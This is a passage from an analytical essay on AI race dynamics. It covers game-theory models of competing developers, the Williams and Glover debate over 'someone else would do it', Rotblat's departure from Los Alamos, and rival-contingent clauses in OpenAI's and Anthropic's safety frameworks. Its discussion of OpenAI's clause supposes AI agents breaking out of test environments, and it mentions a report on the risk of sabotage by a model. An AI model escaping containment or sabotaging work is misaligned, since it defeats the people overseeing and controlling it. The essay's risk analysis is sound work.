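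Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than corner-cutting. With µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is unlikely to beat four others.

### Where a careful team would fit

The teams in the model differ in skill, but they all want the same things and respond to pressure in the same way, so none is especially careful. A newcomer only adds competition, which usually makes matters worse. Someone who believes the careful-player argument could fairly object that the model leaves out the difference in carefulness on which the argument depends.

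Enmity, the closest thing in the model to a difference in character, measures how much a team minds a rival building AI *safely*. A developer that would be nearly as happy with a rival's safe system as with its own has little reason to take fewer precautions. But a developer that wants to win because it thinks its rival's victory would be terrible even if the rival's AI were safe has high enmity, however good its intentions. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states building AI first is of this kind. It may be justified, but in this model it is also a motive for taking fewer precautions.

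Even a developer with no enmity could end up being less careful. In the earlier example, the careful developer had a 5% risk and an even chance of winning, and the total risk was 8.5%. If testing a little less raised its chance of winning to 60% and its own risk to 6%, the total would be 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 12%, or 8.4%. A company that cared only about the total should accept that change, and its rival, now with a 40% chance, would then have a reason to cut its own testing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related "Saviour's Trap", which arises when players differ in how much they invest in safety or in what they believe about the risk.

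### Whether rivals speed up or slow down

Recent models differ on how rivals respond to a careful player. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the best support for the careful-player argument. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms increases both speed and the risk of doom. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to a University of Chicago article about the paper, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

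So a careful entrant can help in this model if its rivals believe it will stay careful. A government project might convince them of that more easily than a company could, because a company has investors and can rewrite its policies, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three laboratories each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as an illustration. In the model, the chance falls to 53% with two laboratories and rises to 81% with four or five. The comparison excludes any risk that an extra laboratory adds merely by existing, so the increase comes entirely from laboratories racing harder.

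Gan then has one of the three laboratories almost stop its capability research. The other two cut the share of computing power they devote to it from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had almost stopped, it would have fallen to 6%, so one laboratory acting alone achieves 27% of that reduction. In this model, the weak form of the many-revolvers objection is true and the strong form is false, since 57% is a terrible risk but much lower than 75%.

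This result depends on some of the model's assumptions. Gan counts the danger from every laboratory's system, so a laboratory that stops removes its own share of the danger. The model therefore doesn't cover the case where only the first system matters. The rivals' reaction also depends on how big the commercial prize is compared with what a losing laboratory keeps. If the prize is small enough, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

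Gan's model also bears on the race to the top, in which rivals copy a careful company's safety practices. When every laboratory raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. That large improvement would count in favor of a company whose example caused it. But the laboratories also respond by racing faster, raising capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%, which offsets part of the gain. If a common rule set their pace instead, the same safety effort would leave a risk of about 4%.

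Some firms might also hold back for selfish reasons. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can tempt firms to deploy too early, but that they sometimes delay to learn from their rivals' experiments.

The 2013 model's surprising result about knowledge has held up less well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time as they watch each other. If each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. The teams in the 2013 model make a single choice, so learning about a rival can only tell them how close the race is. Real developers can react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point. Their result is also a reason to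 want embedded evaluators, as long as rivals can learn what the evaluators find.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The models above let developers choose a speed or a level of safety. The many-revolvers objection is usually about a simpler choice, whether to continue or stop, and people who make it tend to assume that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) argued that it may not be one.

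Grace starts with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes everything the other has, worth 10. If only one player builds, that player gains 9 and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither builds, nothing changes. Each player does better by building whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

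She then changes the game so that if anyone builds, everything is destroyed. Building alone now costs 11 and there is no reason to do it. Finally, she supposes that building brings a 50% chance of destruction and otherwise leads to the original arms race. The payoffs are then halfway between those of the other two games. Her rules also give payoffs for other chances of doom:

| Chance of doom if anyone builds | You build, rival doesn't | Neither builds | Both build | Rival builds, you don't |
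| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 | 0 | −2 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 95% | −10 | 0 | −10.5 | −10 |

At 10%, this is still a prisoner's dilemma. At 50%, it is a *stag hunt*, in which each player does best by copying the other. If your rival stops, stopping gives you 0 and building gives you −1. If your rival builds, building gives you −6 and stopping gives you −10. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together, but who will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to leave. At 95%, building is a mistake even if the rival builds. With Grace's numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at 45%, and above 90% building is a mistake whatever the rival does.

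Other models have the same three zones. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the danger is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, and always hold back when it is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same zones for two players who must each be always safe or always unsafe, with boundaries at risks of about 52% and 92%. The boundaries in each model depend on the payoffs its researchers chose, so they are no evidence of where the real ones are.

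The many-revolvers objection depends on only one comparison in Grace's table, between the last two columns, which shows whether it is better to build if the rival builds. It is better in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so the objection still holds if the AI race turns out to be a stag hunt. The objection fails only in the third game.

Whether a developer has reason to keep to a mutual pause depends on which game it is in. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that agreed to stop could raise its payoff from 0 to 7 by cheating. In the stag hunt, it would want to keep the agreement, provided that it trusted its rival to do the same. An executive who says "we would stop if the others did" is describing a stag hunt, but if he is in a prisoner's dilemma, he would profit from breaking that promise.

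### What one has to believe

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, calculates the threshold between the two games. Let W be the value of winning with a safe system and D the harm of doom. If the rival stops, continuing is the better choice only while the chance of doom is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad as that, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

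By this reckoning, people are in a stag hunt if they put the risk of doom above 10%, as Amodei and Musk have, and think doom would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. The post was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had claimed that a mutual pause couldn't work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also concludes that rival states are in a stag hunt, using the example of a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control.

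The ratio is a matter of opinion, though. A commenter on the post pointed out that someone who expects to use the resources of the whole reachable universe might value winning as much as they fear doom, and that a leader who hopes AI will cure aging has a personal reason to hurry. Trust is also a problem. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable because it is too easy to break out of and a side that fell months behind might never catch up. In a stag hunt, this is an argument for better verification, since a player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to cheat.

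The last two columns of Grace's table depend on a more important assumption, which the post shares: only the first system matters. This is why the table shows that it is better to build if the rival builds, even at an 80% chance of doom. On the same assumption, the post's players should always build if their rival does.

To see how much depends on this, make doom ten times as bad as losing to the rival, so that it costs 100, and suppose that each system has a 20% chance of causing it. If the rival builds:

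| Where the danger comes from | You build too | You don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the first system matters | −21 | −28 |
| Each system adds a separate risk | −37 | −28 |

If each system carries a separate risk of doom, stopping is better even though the rival continues, because two systems together have a 36% chance of causing it. In this example, building in response to a rival is better than stopping only while each system's risk is below about 9%. If only the first system matters, building is better up to a risk of 90%. The philosophy teacher conceded in the comments that if a loser's system can also cause doom, there is a range of risks where stopping is the only sensible choice.

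So the objection depends on believing that losing to the rival is bad and that one's own system would add little to the danger the rival is already creating. The second belief is hard to hold for anyone who thinks a swarm of agents from any company could cause a catastrophe.

Grace's players are equally dangerous, so one that builds in response to the other does so to avoid being robbed, and the world is no safer. The careful-player argument needs two further assumptions, that the player's own system is safer than the rival's and that competing doesn't make the rival more reckless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a related objection, that racing makes opponents more likely to race in the first place.

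Grace also considers players who can divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, a player faces an opponent who puts everything into speed, an uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of the player's safety work also makes the opponent's system safer. Under Grace's other assumptions, which include an opponent somewhat more likely to misuse a victory, the player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though this guarantees losing the race.

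The same could be true in the example of the careful and careless developers. Competing brought the risk down from 12% to 8.5% at best. If the careful developer gave up its chance of winning and its safety work brought the careless one's risk below 8.5%, everyone would be better off than if the careful one had competed. But the careless developer would have to use that work. When Grace made this argument, her friends told her that you don't know the other side will.

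## Weapons work that someone else would do: George the chemist and Joseph Rotblat

The race models treat each developer as a single player, but developers consist of people who could have taken other jobs. An employee can more plausibly say "someone else would do it" than a company can, because an employer usually offers a post that one chemist turns down to the next candidate, while there may be nobody ready to replace a company that leaves a race. Philosophers argued about this excuse in the 1970s, mostly over weapons research.

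### George's job offer

The British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed the excuse that someone else would do the work in 1973, while attacking utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Warburton's anthology *Philosophy* (2005) reprints the passage with a reply by the philosopher Jonathan Glover.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he is opposed to such warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that refusing won't make the job or the laboratory go away. The post will go instead to another young chemist, who has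 no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. He admits that he is making the offer partly because this other candidate alarms him.

The older chemist wants the reluctant George in the post because a keener man would do more harm, so he is making the careful-player argument as well as claiming that George is replaceable.

Someone who counts only outcomes would tell George to take the job, because the research would go more slowly and his family would have some money. The advice would be the same if the other candidate were no keener than George, since the research would go on at the same pace either way and the family would still be better off.

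But this advice depends on there being exactly one post. Suppose the keen chemist would do ten units of weapons research a year and George would do four:

| Situation at the laboratory | Research if George accepts | Research if George refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One post, and the keen chemist is next in line | 4 | 10 |
| Room for both of them | 14 | 10 |
| One post, and nobody else can fill it | 4 | 0 |

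The first row is Williams's story. In the second, George keeps nobody out by accepting; he just adds his work to the other man's. Joining an AI company to keep someone worse out of the job makes sense only in the first case. If the company hires every able researcher it can find, the second case probably applies. If computing power limits the company's progress more than staff numbers do, an extra recruit adds less, but still keeps nobody out.

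### Whose act it is

Williams accepts that George is in the first row and still thinks he would be wrong to take the job. He objects to the utilitarian's reasoning, which holds George responsible for a worse outcome that he knowingly fails to prevent, even though another person causes it. Williams calls this *negative responsibility* and thinks it leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", more than for what other people do.

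Williams tells a second story to show what is missing. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept, but denies that this is obvious. He also says the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", because Jim's refusal gives Pedro an opportunity to kill but doesn't make him do it.

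An executive who says that competitors leave his company no choice makes a claim like the captain's. The executive still makes the decision, although his rivals' plans affect what it will achieve.

In Williams's view, people build their lives around certain commitments, and opposition to chemical weapons may be one of George's. He argues that it is absurd to expect George to set that commitment aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce the best outcome. George would become a channel between everyone else's projects and the best available result. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between what he believes and what he does.

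Williams's argument is persuasive about George, but it gives little guidance on what anyone else should do. The keen chemist has no commitment against the work, so the argument gives him no reason to refuse it. A founder who had built his life around creating AI could perhaps appeal to integrity to justify continuing. The argument does establish that "someone else will do it" doesn't automatically settle the matter for a person who thinks the work is wrong.

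The usual objection to George's refusal is that he is being squeamish and that other people will suffer for it. Williams replies that George's discomfort expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and isn't just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his family's income. Calling it squeamish doesn't show that the belief is mistaken. The objection has more force in Jim's case, because the villagers are there begging him to accept, whereas the people George would protect by taking the job are hypothetical and haven't asked him to.

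### A hundred bandits and ten thousand beans

Glover is much more sympathetic to counting outcomes. His 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" distinguishes two excuses that people often confuse. One is that my act makes only a tiny difference. The other is that it makes none, because someone else would do the same thing.

Sometimes a difference looks small only because the problem is so large. A donation to famine relief won't end the famine, but it may save someone's life, which matters as much to that person as it would if nobody else were hungry.

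Other differences really are tiny. During a power shortage, one person who leaves an electric heater on may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody will notice. Glover's story about bandits shows why such harms still count. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's meal. The following week they want to do it again but have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred baked beans, and nobody can notice losing the pleasure of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. *Bean Counting* (Futility Closet, 2013) quotes an English wording in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", although the villagers have again lost their whole lunch.

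The villagers have lost ten thousand beans, as they did the week before, and each bandit has eaten a hundred. If each theft did no harm, nobody harmed the villagers, although they have nothing to eat. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total. If a hundred acts like mine together cause a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it. He calls this the *principle of divisibility*.

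Applied to AI, the principle rules out the excuse that one developer among many, or one employee among thousands, adds too little danger to matter. In the earlier example of twenty developers whose systems each carried a separate 5% risk, one departure lowered the total risk by just under two percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction prevents about 150 million expected deaths, or 150,000 for each of a thousand employees. These figures are invented, but no plausible change to them would make one person's share as negligible as a single bean.

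Glover himself points out a gap in the principle. If only one person in the country uses electricity during the shortage, the harm is never large enough for anyone to notice, and he is inclined to count it as zero. How much my act matters can therefore depend on how many other people are doing the same. Glover also treats elections separately, because a candidate either wins or loses and most single votes change nothing. A single vote matters more when the result is in doubt. A catastrophe may also have a threshold, but nobody knows where it is, so each contribution has some chance of crossing it.

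Kagan (2011) says the general puzzle might trouble even people who judge acts by their consequences. The puzzle is that when enough people act in a certain way, the result is bad, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does.

### When someone else really will do it

The bandit example doesn't help with George's case, because his replacement would do all of his work and George would prevent none of the harm by refusing. Glover finds the excuse that someone else would do the work disturbing, because people could use it to defend almost anything. Somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or as chief torturer for a police force. This resembles the licence reply, but Glover doesn't think an excuse is false just because terrible people can use it.

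He also does not think that "What if everyone did that?" refutes it. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he says that the question has to include everything relevant about the situation, so it becomes something like "What if every qualified biologist who was offered such a job accepted it, in cases where an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?" The answer is that the research would go on much as before. Leaving out other people's behaviour can lead to dangerous advice. In Glover's example, a state in a balance of terror might conclude that it ought to disarm because the world would be better if every state did. If it alone disarmed, it might be destroyed. He grants that disarming alone would be noble, but says that anyone who recommends it has stopped judging by consequences.

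This is close to the strong form of the many-revolvers objection, and Glover reaches it before considering side effects. Once he considers them, the excuse that someone else would do the work often fails. A chemist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful research, while the person who takes the post might not otherwise have done anything useful. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what other scientists think of the field, and it leaves the chemist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.

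Taking the job would also affect the chemist. Glover imagines someone who takes it partly for the money and partly to slow the research, by working just hard enough to avoid dismissal. George would have to work this way if his usefulness depended on being less productive than his rival. He would have to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine that sort of lying to one part of their lives. Such a person might also come to feel disgusted with himself, and someone who has lost his self-respect is less likely to behave well in other ways.

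Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves *spirals*. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls and still more people stop buying. Refusals might work the same way if each one made the next easier, which is part of the hope behind calls on AI laboratory staff to resign. But nobody can usually predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow.

Glover admits that the side effects won't always be enough. If the chemist has no influence, a large family and no prospect of other work, the excuse may be sound, and Glover thinks we should then accept it. He rejects the alternative, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". Glover says that someone who lives by that rule may be admirable and still be wrong. If Jim lets nineteen more people die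 for the sake of his integrity, he is too possessive about his own virtue.

Only one narrow replaceability claim survives Glover's paper, which is that a particular person will take the post and do at least as much harm in it, and that neither refusing nor the chemist's other work would do enough good to outweigh the drawbacks of refusing. The claims "the problem is too big for me to affect" and "my share is too small to count" both fail. Showing that the project would continue anyway is not enough by itself, since it could continue more slowly or less well.

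Glover concludes that when the excuse is sound, it may sometimes be better not to publish that fact. One worry about his view is that if everyone accepted it, people would apply it carelessly and in their own favour. He thinks people are brighter than this suggests, but also that a moral view can require some secrecy without contradicting itself. AI developers can't keep the argument secret, because they need it to win over recruits and governments, so every competitor hears it too.

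### The physicist who left Los Alamos

George's replacement is certain because Williams made him up. Joseph Rotblat had to make his decision without knowing what would happen otherwise.

Rotblat was a Polish nuclear physicist working in Liverpool when he realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. He later wrote that he abhorred the idea of using his knowledge to build one, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. On a visit home he asked his former supervisor, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein found no errors in the calculations and said that he would never do such work himself, but he left the moral decision to Rotblat. The war began two days after Rotblat got back to Liverpool, and Germany overran Poland within weeks. "My scruples were finally overcome," he wrote, as quoted in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear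 Weapons*.

Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because Germany might build one. He convinced himself that the only way to stop the Germans from using it was for the Allies to have one too and threaten retaliation. He never meant anyone to use the Allied bomb, even against Germany. He led experiments in Liverpool on whether a uranium bomb would work, and then joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build one, at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

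*Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was his first public explanation of why he left. An extract published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account* covers his last year there. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and he felt that this aim betrayed an ally. The physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West.

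Rotblat didn't leave at that point. In a recollection that appears in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, so he kept working, unhappily. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project long before. He asked for permission to go home, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary in the journal Science, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

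The project went on without Rotblat. The first test took place in July 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody can say how much his departure slowed the work, but it can't have been much. Losing one physicist was like turning off one heater in a power shortage. By Glover's reasoning, his departure might count for nothing because nobody else did the same, though a hundred departures could have caused a delay. Japan surrendered about a month after the test, so even a few months' delay might have mattered a great deal.

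Glover's other reason for refusing was the effect on colleagues, but Rotblat's departure had little chance to influence his. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier containing allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that agents had invented the conversations in it, though he had broken a security rule by meeting a contact in Santa Fe. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

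Rotblat's departure therefore couldn't start a spiral, and we can learn little from it about what an open resignation would have done. Its larger effects came through his later work. He moved into medical physics, helped found an association of British atomic scientists, and worked with Bertrand Russell and others in the movement that became the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the nuclear danger. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He might have done some of this even if he had stayed until the end of the war, as several of his Pugwash colleagues did.

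### Why the others stayed

Rotblat thought many scientists at Los Alamos had shared his main motive, the fear of a German bomb, and he wondered why they didn't leave when that fear proved groundless. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the theory was right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to put off the debate until peace because they believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Still others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat regarded these groups as a minority with a social conscience. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

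This is Rotblat's account alone, written forty years later, and he wasn't allowed to discuss his decision with the colleagues it describes. Some of them had a better case for staying than he gives them. The war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people, and anyone who believed that the bomb would end it sooner had a reason to continue that didn't depend on Germany. Leaving would not have stopped the project, and people who stayed could try to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, sent the Secretary of War a report on the consequences of using it. Rotblat had returned to Britain by then and didn't have that opportunity.

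They could also have used his original argument against him. If the prospect of a German bomb justified building one as a deterrent, the prospect of a Soviet bomb might justify it too, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. Rotblat could reply that the Soviets were allies in 1944, and that an American bomb aimed at them might cause the arms race that Bohr feared. But in 1939 he had accepted a rival's possible bomb as reason enough, so he had to explain why it no longer was. He later rejected that reason altogether. In extracts quoted by Miller (2005), he calls his belief in deterrence folly, because Hitler, in his bunker, would probably have ordered the destruction of London whatever the retaliation.

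Working from the inside gave scientists less influence than its defenders hoped. The government dropped the bombs despite the Franck committee's warning. Scientists who put off the debate until after the test had three weeks for it before Hiroshima, and those who waited for peace had no say in whether to use the bomb on Japan.

People who stay may also change. Rotblat found a letter of May 1943 in which Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of Los Alamos, discussed poisoning food with radioactive strontium and advised against trying unless it could kill half a million men. Rotblat was sure that the same scientists would have thought this barbaric in peacetime. George might likewise lose his scruples after a year or two in the weapons laboratory, and the older chemist's plan to have a reluctant man in the post would then fail.

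### What happens when the rival is gone

Rotblat's story suggests a test for anyone who justifies dangerous work by pointing to a rival, which is whether they stop when the rival is gone. Rotblat did stop, though only after months of doubt. He had identified the rival and the danger so precisely that a single fact removed his reason for being there.

Someone can fail the test without having lied. The scientists who stayed to end the war with Japan may have believed in their new reason as sincerely as the old one. But by then the work was under way, and it is much easier to find a reason to finish something than to start it. The people who approved of building a bomb to deter Hitler had not necessarily approved of building one to use on Japan, let alone to subdue the Soviets.

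AI developers are harder to test because they have several rivals, who are unlikely to all disappear. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to be first, and OpenAI kept going after it had pulled ahead. That doesn't quite fail the test, because Google was still building and could catch up, whereas Germany had given up. Some of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause would still apply if every rival stopped. The test applies only to people who say a rival is their reason for doing the work.

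A weaker version would still be useful. A developer that says it must hurry because a competitor is three months behind should slow down when the gap grows to a year. It could also say beforehand how large a lead would be enough and who would measure it. Even that commitment might not hold under pressure. Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project when almost none of his colleagues did, wrote that he couldn't guarantee he wouldn't join such work again if a similar war came.

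## Company safety promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards it plans to have ready when a model reaches them. All three frameworks include provisions that depend on what rivals do, so the many-revolvers objection is company policy as well as something executives say in interviews. The exact wording of these provisions determines what a company has to know about its rivals before it may do less.

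### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", it announced, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions. Before or while adjusting, OpenAI would:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
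- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify what its safeguards would be more protective than, but it presumably means the rival's safeguards. If so, OpenAI could cut its own safeguards a lot when a rival has almost none.

The clause drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported, but it makes sense for some dangers. Suppose three companies' models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, all three companies block such requests, and one of them then removes its block. Anyone who wants that help will go to that company, so the other two blocks now prevent very little. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities first among the dangers it covers.

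The reasoning fails for accidents. Even if a rival's agents are likely to break out of their test environment, that does not make OpenAI's agents less likely to break out of theirs, and a second swarm of escaped agents would add to the harm from the first. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from loosening its containment just because a rival has, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

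OpenAI later published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came much closer to an unconditional promise. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic made the policy more flexible in October 2024, but still described itself as committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

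Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), took effect in July. In it, Anthropic explains that the old policy required it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one developer paused while others trained and released poorly protected systems, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer continue their safety research.

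Anthropic has adopted something close to the strong form of the objection as policy, though it claims only that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe. That claim depends partly on how rivals would behave, and there is little evidence about that. In Gan's model, the remaining laboratories slowed down when one of three nearly stopped. Anthropic also admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic gave up its pledge because it thought a rival was likely to do so.

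Anthropic had another reason to change its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its safety rules, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. A company should not be making a subjective judgement when one of the answers would cost it a lot of money. A critic could conclude from the same dates that Anthropic loosened its rules just as they were about to constrain it, and that could be true even though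 the problem of subjective judgement was real. In Anthropic's favour, it did not rely on its own judgement alone, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### Tied to the mast

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Unlike Odysseus, who couldn't untie himself, Anthropic's board could always change the policy.

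That describes the legal position fairly, but it is a poor defence of the 2023 wording. If Anthropic meant to pause only while others kept similar commitments, it could have said so in the same sentence as the pledge. Amodei describes recruits choosing Anthropic for a responsible practice, and some of them may have had this pledge in mind. If rivals copy what Anthropic does, they can also copy its withdrawal of a pledge.

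Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, included the change in a list of nine ways Anthropic's conduct had fallen short of its image. Amodei replied at length, and thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises Amodei's defence of the new policy as a need for flexibility. Amodei also listed sacrifices the company had made without being required to. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. He thinks the delay probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

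The Mythos case shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a pledge, at least on release, but without one it can also choose to go ahead. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. It had always had that freedom, and supporters wanted the old pledge because it took away the company's freedom to continue.

### What Anthropic still promises

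An appendix to the policy contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
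| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These commitments don't cover the case the many-revolvers objection describes, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe, so it promises only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. The same applies if a competitor is close behind and nobody can tell how careful it is, which is probably the most common case. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

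The promise to delay while ahead also expires as Anthropic keeps it, because delaying shrinks its lead. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and regards three months as a significant lead. It could delay for five months and would then be free to resume, whether or not it had contained the risk. The policy gives no figure for a significant lead. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the American AI companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If that's right, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will "soon" catch up.

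On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold. The company counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but had called that assessment uncertain.

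Under the old policy, Anthropic would have responded to a finding like this by asking whether its safeguards were ready. Now it also has to ask where its competitors are. At the end of that month it delayed a training run by six weeks, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary rather than required by the appendix.

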